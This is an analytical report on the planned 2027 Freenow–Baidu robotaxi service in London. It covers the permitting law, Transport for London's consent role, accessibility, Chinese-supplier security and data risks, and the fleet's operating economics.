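Part 5 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers passenger services in vehicles that drive themselves and in vehicles that a company is still developing to do so. A permit can therefore cover rides with a safety driver, as the business group BusinessLDN (2026) noted in its evidence to the London Assembly.

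Each permit specifies an area and the vehicles that may operate there. Under section 83 of the Act, the ordinary licensing laws for taxis, private hire vehicles and buses do not apply within those limits. The government expects most permitted services to resemble private hire, with passengers booking through an app, but an RT6 running under a permit would not legally be a private hire vehicle. If it carried paying passengers outside the permitted area, the ordinary laws would apply.

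This could help Freenow even before it removes the safety driver, because the unfamiliar RT6 would not need a private hire licence. The Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026) still requires anyone supervising a taxi-like service during the pilot period to hold a taxi or private hire driver's licence, which involves criminal-record and medical checks. Freenow would need Transport for London's agreement with or without a safety driver.

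For now, companies may choose between the permit and the ordinary licences. The government expects the permit to become compulsory for driverless passenger services once the full Act is in force.

### How long a permit lasts and how a company can lose it

A permit can last up to five years, the same as a private hire operator's licence, but the first ones will last around 12 to 18 months. A holder can apply for renewal between six and two months before the permit expires. If Freenow received a 12-month permit on 1 June 2027, it would have to apply between 1 December 2027 and 1 April 2028, after six to ten months of service. If the DVSA had not decided by June 2028, the old permit would stay valid until it did, up to the five-year limit.

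Permit applications are free during the pilot period. When the government asked about this, 46% of respondents disagreed and 40% agreed. A taxi trade journal objected that multinational companies would pay nothing while competing with drivers and operators who pay for their licences. Twelve of the 17 local authorities that answered also disagreed, mostly because they would have to fund their own work on consent. The government went ahead because it does not yet know what the scheme costs to run, and it plans to charge later.

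Permit holders must publish reports on their service. The Department for Transport expects these to cover safety incidents, complaints, the number of vehicles, the miles they drive and the journeys they provide. Freenow and Baidu publish almost none of this about their tests in Brent, so a permit would give Londoners their first regular figures on the RT6. Holders must also tell the DVSA about any failure or damage that affects safety, and report certain accidents to the police when no safety driver is there to do it.

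The DVSA can vary, suspend or withdraw a permit on several grounds, including these:

- The holder breaks a condition or an undertaking.
- The holder made a false statement in its application, even unknowingly, or stated an expectation that it has not met.
- A car commits a serious or repeated traffic offence, or several cars commit similar ones.
- Officials reasonably believe that a car is unsafe, seriously disrupts traffic, or unacceptably delays emergency workers.

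Normally the DVSA has to give notice and invite comments before it acts. In an urgent case it can suspend the permit first and hear from the company afterwards. A stoppage like the one in Wuhan would almost certainly justify an immediate suspension.

Like the special order, the permit is poorly suited to dealing with small offences, because the DVSA cannot fine permit holders until the full Act is in force.

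A company that disagrees with a DVSA decision has 28 days to ask the DVSA to review it. The DVSA must acknowledge the request within 14 days and estimate when the review will finish. Several companies wanted an independent reviewer, and one developer pointed out that the Law Commissions had recommended appeals to a tribunal. The government considers an internal review proportionate while there are few services.

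### From the DVSA to the police and the emergency services

The government's guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits*, encourages a company to approach Transport for London before it applies, while it can still change the service in response to objections. The company then sends its application to the DVSA, which examines the proposed service.

The DVSA must consult every traffic authority that the service is likely to affect substantially. For a service in Brent, these would presumably be the council and Transport for London. Transport for London would therefore give an opinion as a road manager and also decide, as the taxi licensing authority, whether to consent to the permit. The council can object, but only Transport for London can veto the permit.

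The DVSA also consults the affected police force and the emergency services. The police may want to know who will answer when an officer needs to move a car, and how quickly. Lightwood (2026), the minister responsible for the scheme, told Parliament in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* that the government had changed the draft regulations after the consultation so that officials could share more information with emergency responders. Operators will initially provide rescue information and help with training voluntarily, and the government may introduce further rules if they don't.

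In her foreword to the October report by the London Assembly's Transport Committee, its chair, Caroline Russell, described evidence of "disjointed interactions with emergency services". The London Assembly wants Transport for London to demand clear plans for these interactions from each applicant, although the DVSA will already have consulted the emergency services.

### Yes or no within six weeks

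Once the DVSA is content for an application to proceed, it formally asks Transport for London for consent. Transport for London then has six weeks to answer, counting the day it receives the request. For a request received on 1 September 2027, the answer would be due by 12 October.

Transport for London must either give or refuse consent, and it must give written reasons for a refusal. If it misses the deadline or refuses without giving reasons, the law treats it as having consented.

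The Act sets no test for consent. The guidance suggests matters that an authority may want to consider:

- whether the service fits local transport, environmental and taxi policies
- how well the company has consulted the people and organisations it would affect
- the area, the pick-up points, and what the cars do between trips
- the number and type of vehicles
- the operating hours, and what the service offers disabled passengers.

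The list is not exhaustive, so Transport for London has wide discretion. It does not have to assess whether the car can drive safely, because national agencies do that. Developers told the government they feared local authorities would repeat the national safety tests anyway. They asked for examples of reasonable and unreasonable grounds for refusal, but the guidance leaves authorities to work these out. A refusal based on congestion would probably be easier to defend than one based on a fresh assessment of Baidu's software, unless Transport for London found a danger specific to London that the national agencies missed.

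If Transport for London refuses consent, the DVSA cannot grant the permit and the application ends. The company has no statutory right of appeal, and the DVSA's internal review does not cover decisions by a consenting authority. The company can use any complaints or review procedure that Transport for London offers, or ask the High Court for judicial review. A judge would consider whether the decision was lawful and rational, not whether robotaxis are good for London, and would usually tell Transport for London to decide again if the decision failed that test. Even a successful case could take too long for a company trying to launch in 2027. Changing the service and applying again would often be quicker.

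Transport for London cannot attach conditions to its consent. Christina Calderato, its director of strategy, told the Assembly that "we have no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street", as Wright reported. That is broadly true, but slightly too pessimistic. If Freenow agreed in early talks to run no more than 20 cars, all in Brent, and wrote this into its application, the DVSA could specify those cars and that area in the permit, and could act if Freenow broke its undertakings. In ordinary cases, Transport for London would also have the right to comment before the DVSA varied the permit. But Transport for London would still depend on the DVSA to enforce the terms it had negotiated.

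Consent covers only the area of the authority that gives it. Transport for London licenses taxis and private hire vehicles throughout Greater London, so one consent could cover a trip from Wembley to Heathrow. A trip from Wembley to Watford, which is just outside Greater London, would also need another authority's consent. The government does not expect services to cross such boundaries during the pilot period.

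### Why Transport for London does not issue the permit

Transport for London licenses the capital's taxis and private hire vehicles, but the government gave the job of licensing robotaxis to a national agency. Connick explained to the Assembly that this was because the Law Commissions had found that the existing licences fit driverless cars badly. For example, a car club lends its customers a car, while a private hire company drives them somewhere. If the borrowed car can drive itself to the customer's destination, the difference largely disappears.

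The commissions also wanted consistent rules and enough technical expertise to apply them. Developers made a similar argument in the consultation, and one said it was not feasible to design vehicles or software separately for each city. The government responded by setting safety standards nationally and letting local authorities judge the effect on their own streets.

This is a good argument for testing the software nationally, since Baidu's driving system needs the same basic skills in Leeds as in London. It is a weaker argument for keeping decisions about fleet size away from Transport for London, because congestion differs greatly between cities and managing it takes local knowledge more than software expertise. In June 2026 the government had no plans to change the arrangement, but Connick promised to keep it under review as more services start.

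### The argument over early services

Lightwood argued for the scheme, saying automated services could make roads safer, give disabled and older people more independence, and attract investment and skilled jobs. The government would also learn from small early services how to run the full regime. Supporters in business mainly want a predictable process. techUK asked Transport for London and the Mayor to tell operators as early as possible what they expect, and to keep those expectations consistent with national guidance.

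In December 2025 the Mayor, Sadiq Khan, said that consent would depend on whether an application supported his Transport Strategy, according to TaxiPoint's *Mayor of London pledges to work with taxi trade*. He wanted London to lead in innovation without sacrificing jobs. The strategy aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries on the roads, cut traffic by 10 to 15 per cent, and have people make 80 per cent of trips on foot, by bicycle or by public transport. The London Assembly (2026) highlighted these targets when it called for evidence on robotaxis. TfL's own policy is that self-driving services should also improve air quality, security and access for disabled people.

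Whether an RT6 helps with these targets depends on how its passengers would otherwise have travelled. Someone who switches from a bus adds to traffic, while someone who would have taken a minicab makes little difference unless the robotaxi drives further between customers than a minicab would.

At first, the robotaxis would have a tiny effect on traffic. Fifty RT6s each driving 150 miles a day would cover 7,500 miles, while London's roads carry more than 50 million vehicle miles a day. Congestion is therefore a weak reason to refuse a small pilot, but it will be a much more serious concern when companies want thousands of cars, because Transport for London cannot currently cap their number.

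Relations between Transport for London and the Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, were tense by spring. On 29 April, *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London* (Stonham, 2026) reported Transport for London's warning that no current autonomous vehicle met its licensing standards for carrying paying passengers. The warning shows Transport for London's caution, but it does not settle what would happen to an APS application, because the permit replaces those licensing rules. Transport for London did license Wayve's supervised cars in August.

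People disagree about why the government missed its spring 2026 target for driverless services. Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that Transport for London had refused to produce the guidelines companies needed. For *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, Kersley (2026) spoke to current and former insiders at Transport for London and concluded that the causes were more complicated, citing infighting there, a power struggle at City Hall involving the Green Party, and the limits of the technology.

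Wright adds that Andy Burnham's government seems less comfortable with the pace than Keir Starmer's was. He also reports that none of the three prospective operators, including Freenow, had applied by mid-October, so it is hard to blame Transport for London alone. Its guidance would help companies design an acceptable service, but the law does not require them to wait for it. Freenow could apply now, and Transport for London would have to answer within six weeks of the DVSA requesting its consent, though it might refuse.

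### The Assembly's verdict and what has happened since

Russell said in August that she did not expect consent yet, because the Transport Committee still had many questions about how companies would keep passengers safe from other people. The committee published its final report on 12 October, according to the London Assembly's *DfT v TfL* (2026). The committee had not heard enough evidence to persuade it that London should welcome robotaxi services.

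Safety was one of the committee's main doubts. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, questioned the operators' safety claims. The committee was also unconvinced that results from American cities would carry over to London. This objection is fair, and it applies more strongly to Baidu, whose published safety evidence is much thinner than Waymo's.

The committee recommended that Transport for London require operators to share data, meet strict safety standards and monitor the miles their cars drive empty. It also wants the government to let Transport for London issue and withdraw permits and limit fleet sizes when the full regime starts in 2027. The Mayor, Sadiq Khan, was lobbying for more powers and had raised the possibility of a cap, according to a Guardian report that EconoTimes summarised on 1 November, but he had given no number or timetable.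 The government would have to agree to any new powers, which the Assembly can only recommend.

The committee could also cite public opinion. YouGov surveyed 1,053 Londoners for the committee in June, and 42% opposed the introduction of robotaxis while 29% supported it. The most common worries included road danger (41%) and technical failure (39%), according to the London Assembly. Only 29% said they were likely to use a robotaxi, whereas 58% of Londoners in Freenow's survey said they would probably try an autonomous vehicle. Trying something once is a smaller commitment than using it, which may explain part of the gap. The YouGov figure is still the safer guide to demand, given the apparent confusion in Freenow's survey.

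No consent or refusal for a driverless service in London had become public by early December 2026. In October Transport for London was still drafting its guidance and had given no publication date. On 3 December the London Assembly's *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology* (2026) called on the Mayor and Transport for London to research a model led by public transport instead. Such research might influence policy for the late 2020s, but Freenow's timetable depends on the guidance. If the guidance does not appear until the summer of 2027, Freenow will have little time to adapt its service for a launch that year.

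### Passengers who rely on the driver

A driverless RT6 has nobody on board to help passengers. Taxi drivers put out ramps, guide blind passengers to the door, load shopping and notice when somebody is ill. Drivers of taxis and private hire vehicles also have legal duties to carry disabled passengers and give them reasonable help without charging extra.

The DVSA must consider how far the service would improve understanding of what older and disabled passengers need when it assesses a permit application. Applicants therefore have a reason to explain what they will test, with whom, and how they will use the results. This requirement does not mean that every car must take a wheelchair. After launch, the permit holder must publish reports on what it does for older and disabled passengers and how it protects passengers generally.

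Lightwood also announced an Accessibility Advisory Panel to advise the Department for Transport and help it write guidance on good practice. The panel has no legal powers, so it can't reject an application.

The cars on trial in London are not wheelchair accessible, according to the London Assembly. The RT6's flat floor and sliding doors may suit someone who walks with difficulty. A passenger who stays in a wheelchair also needs a ramp, enough headroom, a way to secure the chair, and someone to operate the equipment if the car can't. Disabled campaigners have raised concerns about safety as well as access. Giles (2026) reported in *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'* that they see robotaxis as a distraction from the greater need to make public transport accessible.

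Freenow could serve passengers who need help in three ways. Remote staff could guide a blind passenger to the car by voice and hold it at the kerb for longer, but they couldn't push a wheelchair. A passenger assistant could travel in the car, but this would cancel much of the saving from removing the driver. During supervised rides, the safety driver could do the assistant's job. Finally, Freenow could use its existing network to send a black cab, which has a ramp and a driver, whenever a passenger asks for one.

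The black cab is the most practical option for 2027, but disabled passengers would still have a separate service and could wait longer if few cabs were nearby. Freenow would also learn very little about making the RT6 itself accessible, which the DVSA has to consider. Freenow would have a stronger application if it offered the cab as a backup and tested an adapted RT6 with disabled passengers.

Similar problems arise when another person endangers a passenger. One local authority told the government that many areas train drivers to spot signs of exploitation, and asked who would do so in a driverless car. Cameras, a panic button and remote staff can do part of the driver's job if someone answers quickly. The Department for Transport initially expects only basic criminal-record checks for remote staff, because they never meet passengers and operators would normally record their conversations.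 The Assembly's committee heard no convincing plan for passengers facing assault, coercion or a medical emergency. Freenow should expect Transport for London to ask for such a plan before it consents.

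## Security and data in a Chinese-built robotaxi

The cameras in an RT6 let remote staff see a passenger in trouble, but they also film every other passenger. Some British politicians object to the cars because the company behind the cameras is subject to Chinese law. Their objections often treat three separate risks as one: someone might obtain the images and journey records, someone might interfere with the cars through a software update or a remote link, and London might come to depend on a supplier that later withdraws. Keeping the data in Britain helps only with the first risk.

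### What an RT6 records and where it goes

An RT6 records far more people than it carries. Its outside cameras film pedestrians, number plates and front doors, and its lidar measures how people move. In its notice on filming public roads, Uber acknowledges that cameras may capture faces and number plates, but says its lidar and radar data cannot identify anyone. That claim is reasonable for lidar alone, but it matters less when a camera on the same car films the same person at the same time.

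Apollo Go's cars in China also have cameras inside. In 2024 its customer service staff said the cameras were for safety and supervision during testing, and that the company would not collect or store footage unless a customer asked to see it, according to Pandaily's *Apollo Go Responds to In-Car Surveillance Cameras*. This doesn't quite make sense, because the company can only show a customer footage it has already stored. The London cars will almost certainly film passengers too, because the Department for Transport expects operators of pilot services to detect problems with passengers during a journey.

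The booking app also collects each passenger's name, payment method and trip history. A regular customer's trips can reveal where they live and work and which clinic they visit. RUSI, a British defence think tank, warned in a paper on ride-hailing apps that passengers have no way of knowing how companies store their data or who can see it.

A robotaxi produces too much data to upload in full. If each of 12 cameras produces 5 megabits of compressed video per second, the car records 27 gigabytes an hour, and 50 cars working ten hours a day record 13.5 terabytes. Companies therefore usually keep most recordings on board for a while and copy the useful parts at the depot. Over the mobile network, a car typically sends its position and condition, short clips of unusual events, and live video when it needs help.

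Syrytczyk, a researcher at a new think tank, the Institute for Driverless Transport, writes in *A thousand Chinese Robotaxis could lock down London* that Apollo Go has promised to store all its service data in the UK. He does not quote the promise, so it is unclear whether it covers recordings from the tests in Brent.

| Data | Who would probably hold it | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings, payments and trip history | Freenow and Lyft | How much Baidu receives with each trip |
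| Video and sound from inside the car | Whoever employs the remote staff | How long they keep it |
| Video and lidar from outside the car | Baidu, to improve the driving software | Whether engineers in China can open it |
| Position, speed and faults | Lyft for daily operations, Baidu for technical support | Whether Baidu receives it live |

Someone in Beijing with the right login can read data stored on a server in London. Baidu's engineers need the recordings to teach the software about British roads. If those engineers work for a separate company in China, British data protection law treats giving them access as a transfer abroad. China is not on Britain's list of countries with adequate data protection, as Sarah Edwards, a Labour MP, pointed out in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The companies would therefore need other safeguards, such as contract terms, but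 a contract is weak protection against a demand from the Chinese state.

The companies have said little about security and data. When Lyft signed its European agreement with Baidu, Risher named privacy as a benefit of automated vehicles, according to Apollo Go's *Lyft Partners with Baidu to Deploy Autonomous Rides Across Europe*. He may have meant the absence of a driver. In Freenow's own survey, 41% of respondents said they would value quiet "me time" on a journey, but a quiet car can still have a camera in it. Lyft did not mention data storage, access or cyber security in its July release, and neither did O'Gorman when he listed the challenges of robotaxis in UKTN's *In conversation with* (2026).

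Lyft's *Enjoy the ride — and your privacy* promises to tell people what data the company collects and how it uses and shares it. Waymo already has a privacy policy that covers the cameras and sensors on its vehicles. NIO, a Chinese carmaker, puts a camera symbol and a QR code on the cars it uses to film British and European roads, so that pedestrians can look up the privacy notice. The raw footage is first encrypted and stored on board. Freenow and Baidu have not announced anything similar for Brent. In a YouGov survey for the London Assembly (2026), only 17% of Londoners said they trust companies planning robotaxi services to collect and analyse personal data.

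### Getting hold of pictures and journeys

The Chinese government might only have to ask Baidu for this data, whereas a criminal would have to break into a server, steal a login or bribe an employee. China's 2017 intelligence law requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, so Baidu could be unable to refuse. But Baidu can hand over only data it can access, so the companies could reduce the risk by blurring faces and number plates before Baidu's engineers see the footage, and by keeping customers' names with Freenow.

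Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, told the parliamentary magazine The House that he was most concerned for dissidents and people from Hong Kong, Tibet and the Uyghur community (*Who's Behind The Wheel Of Self-Driving Taxis?*, 2026). Beijing has offered bounties for Hong Kong campaigners who fled abroad, so the fear has some basis. Still, a few dozen cars would be a poor way to follow someone around London. Madeline Carr, a cyber security professor, told the committee that a phone is a much easier way to find out where someone was. If a dissident used the service regularly, their trip history would reveal more than occasional sightings by passing cars.

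Syrytczyk adds that someone could send cars past important buildings to watch who goes in and out. Lyft is due to run the marketplace, so Baidu would need Lyft's help or a way to bypass its dispatch system to do this. Baidu could search footage from ordinary trips without either. Some military officials already forbid staff to connect phones to Chinese vehicles or discuss sensitive matters in them, though the Ministry of Defence has no central policy restricting such vehicles on its land.

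### Interfering with a car

A car that receives software updates over the air installs a new version only if it has a valid digital signature, which the manufacturer creates with a signing key. An outside attacker must steal the key, get into the computers where the manufacturer builds the software, or find a flaw in the signature check. The manufacturer already holds the key, so it can sign a harmful update itself. A government that wanted such an update would need the cooperation of the employees who write and approve the software, or enough access to deceive them.

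It is not public whether Baidu, Lyft or both will be able to send updates to the London cars. Syrytczyk considers this more important than where the data is stored. He is right in terms of physical danger, because a bad update can change how every car in the fleet drives.

The more a car lets remote operators do, the more dangerous its remote link is. If an RT6 accepts only advice, someone with a stolen login could delay it or send it the wrong way, but should not be able to steer it into a wall. The remote driving that Smith described in Wuhan would give an intruder much more control. The advice-only rule for British pilot schemes limits this danger if Baidu has removed remote driving from the software or securely disabled it.

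The clearest evidence of remote access comes from Norwegian tests of other vehicles. Tor Indstøy, who leads a project that examines connected cars and buses, told the Business and Trade Committee that a Chinese-made Yutong bus had a mobile modem with direct access to its battery or engine system. He said the bus could be stopped from China but could not be used for surveillance because it had no connected cameras. Ruter, Oslo's transport authority, has the same make of bus, and Norwegian authorities moved to block data access and remote shutdown. The findings do not show that anyone has tried to stop a bus remotely. Syrytczyk said nobody has found a "kill switch" on the roughly 700 Yutong buses in Britain.

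An operator needs some way to halt a faulty car, so finding a remote stop command in an RT6 would not be sinister in itself. Sobel accepts that remote stop switches should exist but wants the government of the country where the vehicle operates to control them.

Other attacks don't require help from a manufacturer or a state. Indstøy examined a car whose tyre-pressure sensors sent unencrypted signals. He told MPs that a person with a laptop and a $10 component could fake a flat tyre and make the car stop, after perhaps a week's work with help from AI. The attacker has to be near the car, so this threatens one vehicle or stretch of road rather than a whole fleet. Baidu should have to show that the RT6's sensors can resist the same trick, although the car Indstøy described was not an RT6.

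Syrytczyk writes that the stoppage in Wuhan was described as a cyber security incident, but the police suspected a system failure, so it is not evidence of an attack. A deliberate shutdown could look much the same from the street. Fifty stopped cars would be a serious nuisance in London for an evening, but several thousand could block ambulances across the city.

### Depending on Baidu

A government could exploit London's dependence on Baidu without tampering with the cars, by restricting exports of spare parts or ordering the company to stop supplying maps and updates. The RT6s might keep running for a while, but Freenow could not safely operate them for long on old maps and unpatched software.

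Charles Parton, a former British diplomat, told the committee that dependence was the greatest danger, followed by sabotage and then data. He was speaking mainly about cellular modules, the parts that connect cars and other equipment to mobile networks. Chinese firms had 66.8% of the relevant world market in 2022, according to Leigh Ingham, a member of the committee. Parton pointed out that a Jaguar Land Rover with a Chinese module would have the same weaknesses as a Chinese car. Banning only Chinese robotaxis would therefore not address most of his concern.

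He also thinks the modules are fairly easy to replace, because they are not very advanced and companies in other countries make them. Baidu's driving software would be harder to replace, because another developer would have to adapt its own system to the RT6's sensors and controls, test it, and seek approval again.

For a small service in 2027, however, dependence is the least urgent of these risks, because Freenow would still have its taxis and private hire vehicles if every RT6 stopped. Dependence would become more urgent if thousands of robotaxis replaced a large share of those drivers. Britain has already found it expensive to postpone such decisions. In 2020 the government banned new equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in 5G networks and gave operators until the end of 2027 to remove what they had already installed.

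### Security rules for a pilot

The Department for Transport's pilot rules cover the car and the company that operates it. For the car, the VCA bases its assessment on two UN regulations:

- Regulation 155 covers cyber security. A manufacturer must identify how attackers could reach a vehicle, protect and test it, and keep watching for new threats once it is on the road.
- Regulation 156 covers software updates. A manufacturer must control and record versions, check that an update is safe and compatible, and protect it from tampering.

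The VCA also looks at whether remote services could endanger the cars. Both regulations help protect against hackers, but neither can do much about a manufacturer that misuses its own signing key.

The operator must assess itself against the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework and supply evidence. The framework covers managing risk, preventing attacks, detecting them and limiting the damage. Officials can ask for a diagram of how data moves between the car and its remote staff, which would resolve many of the questions about the RT6. The operator must also document how it handles data and prove that its storage locations are secure. The Department for Transport does not require the data to be stored in Britain.

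The rules on insider risk are more detailed and require the operator to assess every role in its remote centres, depots and customer support offices. It should consider whether a worker can influence the car's path, override a safety system, watch video or talk to passengers. The department may demand more than a basic criminal-record check for remote workers with a high degree of control. It also expects locked and monitored control rooms, electronic entry logs, and escorts for cleaners and visitors.

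Applicants must describe where remote staff work and justify their arrangements, including any work from home. The staff do not have to be in Britain. The guidance does not rule out a remote centre in China, though it might be hard to defend to officials.

The operator must notify the government within 72 hours of learning of a suspected or confirmed cyber attack on the cars or its own systems, and send a fuller report within 30 days. The same deadlines apply to newly discovered weaknesses in the cars. The 24-hour limit would still apply to a collision caused by an attack.

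These rules do not cover the trial in Brent, but data protection law does.

### The argument in Parliament

Transport Secretary Heidi Alexander welcomed the Baidu partnerships in December 2025 as a "vote of confidence" in the government's plans. Asked later about security, a government spokesperson told The House that every proposed deployment would face rigorous safety and cyber security assessments.

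Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, wants ministers to block any pilot that uses Chinese technology. Wera Hobhouse, a Liberal Democrat MP, would wait until the government can prove there is no risk to national security or public safety, a test that no connected car from any manufacturer could pass. Sam Goodman of the China Strategic Risks Institute argued more specifically that Baidu was hard to trust because of its role in Chinese internet censorship and its duty to share data with the security ministry.

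Baidu did not reply to the magazine but has previously denied links to the Chinese state and military. Uber said it works only with partners that meet its standards and comply with the law on safety, security and privacy. Lyft, which will run Freenow's service, did not reply.

Specialists rank the risks differently. Alessandro Arduino of King's College London put data theft by malicious actors ahead of a kill switch, whereas Parton put them in the opposite order. Carr stressed that cars of every nationality send data to their makers and that hackers can attack any of them. These problems are not uniquely Chinese, but it still matters which government can compel the maker to cooperate.

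The hearing's chair, Liam Byrne, concluded that the threat was serious and that nobody on the panel was clear about who was responsible for policing it. The VCA can examine an RT6 and its updates, but ministers have to decide how far Britain should trust a Chinese supplier.

### The American ban and the Swiss alternative

The United States at first let Chinese companies test self-driving cars in California with no extra oversight of their data. A think-tank specialist told Fortune (2024) that there was "no one in charge". In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars.

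Parton told MPs the deadlines were the end of 2026 for software and the end of 2029 for hardware, while GB News' *UK could see launch of self-driving cars under global expansion plans* dates the software ban from 2027. The dates differ because the US rule applies by model year. The software ban starts with 2027 models, some of which went on sale in 2026, and covers automated driving as well as connectivity. The hardware ban starts with 2030 models and covers the parts that connect a car to outside networks, not its lidars or its whole body. Chinese-controlled manufacturers also face limits on selling connected cars in the US, even if they build them there.

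Under this rule, Baidu could not sell Lyft a new RT6 for its American network. Lyft is preparing to offer Londoners a car that the American government considers a security risk. The rule is based on who controls the technology rather than on tests of each model, so it does not prove that the car is unsafe. British carmakers also have to take the rule seriously, since America buys roughly 15 to 18 per cent of their cars, by Parton's estimate.

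Switzerland offers a less drastic model. PostBus will own its RT6s and the data they collect, according to Syrytczyk. It will have full operational control and may take the cars apart to look for hidden switches. All remote operators must work in Switzerland and hold Swiss driving licences. These terms would make it harder to misuse the cars or their data without PostBus noticing, but PostBus would still need Baidu's software.

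Freenow could offer London similar terms without waiting for a change in the law. It could disclose who may approve an update, employ the remote staff in Britain, and let independent engineers inspect the cars and their network traffic. Inspections would have to continue after launch because an update could change where the cars send data. The car that Indstøy's team studied sent data to a server in Beijing until its maker reprogrammed it to use one in Frankfurt.

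## Booking, fleet operation, costs and competitors

Passengers will book an RT6 through the Freenow app. The companies have announced the hybrid network and the 2027 start, but not the price, service area, operating hours or how the app will offer a choice of car. Such details have to be inferred from British rules and Uber's service with Wayve.

### A ride from Wembley to Willesden Green

If a passenger in Wembley used the app one evening in late 2027 to book a trip of about four miles to Willesden Green, Freenow would have to run several checks before offering her an RT6. The whole route would have to be inside the permitted area, the hour and weather would have to suit the driving system, and a car with enough charge would have to be nearby. If any check failed, Freenow would send a human driver, and she might not know that an RT6 had been considered.

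If every check passed, the customer would probably be offered an RT6 and could decline it, as Uber's customers can with the Wayve cars. Freenow has good reason to copy this, because customers who insisted on an RT6 would often wait a long time. It could also quote a fixed price in advance. Transport for London's rules on metered black cab fares would not apply to a car running under an APS permit.

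The app would then direct the passenger to a place where the car may legally stop, perhaps a short walk away. The passenger would probably unlock the door with a phone and confirm that they were ready to leave.

If an RT6 came to a closed road, its software would request guidance from remote staff. If it broke down, Freenow would still have to get the passenger to their destination, since the pilot rules require a plan for stranded passengers. Freenow could send the nearest cab. The app would charge the passenger's stored card at the end of the trip. The companies have not said what the passenger would pay for a journey that began in an RT6 and ended in a cab.

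### Why a small fleet needs human drivers

Risher said in December 2025 that the hybrid network would serve late-night trips, Heathrow rides and early commutes across town (quoted in Saha, 2025, *Baidu lines up London robotaxi launch via Uber and Lyft partnerships*). A fleet of tens of vehicles cannot cover all of these trips.

A small fleet has to stay in a small area to be useful, mostly because spreading the cars out lengthens the wait. If idle cars are scattered at random over an area, the average straight-line distance from a customer to the nearest one is half the square root of the area divided by the number of cars. Brent covers about 43 square kilometres, so with ten idle RT6s the average is about 1 kilometre. At 20 kilometres per hour, and allowing for bends in the streets, a car would arrive in roughly four minutes. Across all of Greater London, the same ten cars would be an average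 of 6.3 kilometres away and the wait would be about 24 minutes. Only human drivers can take customers who want to leave the fleet's small area.

Human drivers also cover peaks in demand. Suppose the area produces 30 suitable requests an hour at midday and 150 on a Friday evening, and each car can complete one and a half trips an hour. A robotaxi-only service would need 100 cars for Friday evening, and 80 of them would stand idle at midday. A hybrid service could keep 20 RT6s busy all day and leave the other 120 trips an hour on Friday evening to human drivers.

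According to TBPN Digest's *Lyft posts best earnings ever* (2025), a secondary summary, Risher similarly told investors that human drivers remain essential because the supply of automated vehicles falls far short of demand. Lyft's own figures support this argument. Lyft (2026) reported 262 million rides between April and June, or about 2.9 million a day, while fifty RT6s making 20 trips each would add 1,000 a day.

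The same geometry means that adding cars where many are already idle does little to deliver the faster pickups Freenow promises. If Freenow already has 100 idle cars in an area, ten more shorten the average pickup distance by about 5%, which cuts a four-minute wait by 12 seconds.

Lyft also expects automated cars to attract people who don't use ride-hailing now, and has told investors that many riders who try them go on to take rides with human drivers. Thomas Zimmermann, Freenow's chief executive, hopes the RT6s will encourage Londoners to choose shared transport over their own cars. Rides at about the usual price seem unlikely to persuade many people to sell their cars, but some of those people may well download the app to book one, which would have some value to Freenow even if the rides lost money.

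### Who looks after the cars

Ride-hailing drivers usually charge, wash and repair their own cars or rent one from somebody who does. A robotaxi has no driver, so its operator has to do all of this work. Lyft counts cleaning, charging and maintenance among the biggest hurdles to running automated cars in large numbers, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Lyft (LYFT)* (2025), a summary of Lyft's remarks at an investor conference.

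Lyft's fleet subsidiary, Flexdrive, manages about 15,000 vehicles, according to TBPN Digest. In prepared remarks on its third-quarter results, Lyft (2025) called Flexdrive the "operational backbone" of its planned launches, including those in Europe with Baidu. Flexdrive built its business renting cars to Lyft drivers in North America, so Freenow may also need contractors in London.

| Task | What is public | Likely arrangement |
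|---|---|---|
| Owning the cars | TaxiPoint reported an order by Lyft | Lyft or a finance company |
| Charging and cleaning | Flexdrive supports the European launches | Flexdrive, perhaps with a London contractor |
| Repairs | Baidu provides technical support | A garage for tyres and bodywork, Baidu for sensors and computers |
| Insurance | Nothing | The operator buys the policy, and the contract divides the cost |
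| Remote assistance | Lyft runs daily operations | Lyft or Baidu staff, using Baidu's system |

Who will own the London cars is the hardest part of the operation to guess. PostBus will own its RT6s in Switzerland, while Waymo owns its cars in Nashville and pays Flexdrive to look after them. For Lyft's planned service in Dallas, the Japanese trading company Marubeni agreed to own the vehicles. Any of these arrangements would work in London. The owner bears the loss if Baidu releases a better model in two years or regulators take the cars off the road.

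### What one trip might cost

Neither Lyft nor Baidu has published the cost of a robotaxi trip in London. The rough estimate here assumes a fleet of 50 driverless RT6s working 16 hours a day, every day of the year. It also assumes that each car makes 20 paid trips and drives 150 miles a day. That averages 7.5 miles per trip, five with a passenger and 2.5 without.

The RT6 costs roughly £22,000 in China. The example assumes a total of twice that once shipping, tax, certification and adaptation for Britain are included. All the other figures are assumptions too.

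| Item | Assumption | Cost per car per day | Cost per trip if this item doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | £45,000, lasting five years | £25 | £10.25 |
| Depot | Rent, chargers and staff | £50 | £11.50 |
| Remote staff | One worker for ten cars, at £25 an hour | £40 | £11.00 |
| Insurance | £7,300 a year | £20 | £10.00 |
| Cleaning | Two short cleans a day | £15 | £9.75 |
| Repairs | 10p a mile | £15 | £9.75 |
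| Energy | 60 kilowatt-hours at 25p | £15 | £9.75 |
| Total | | £180 | |

At 20 trips a day, £180 comes to £9 a trip. This leaves out Baidu's charge for the software, interest on the money spent on the cars, and Freenow's spending on marketing, customer service and card payments.

The number of trips a day affects the cost per trip more than any single expense does. Only energy and repairs, together about £1.50 a trip, depend on how far the car drives. The other costs total £150 a day however many trips the car makes, so the cost per trip is £150 divided by the number of daily trips, plus £1.50. That is £16.50 at ten trips a day and £6.50 at 30.

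Twenty trips per car per day is a reasonable target for an established service. Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in early 2026 with about 3,000 cars, or about 19 per car per day. A new service in one borough would probably start well below that. The hybrid network helps because Freenow can keep the RT6 fleet small enough to stay busy and send the remaining bookings to human drivers.

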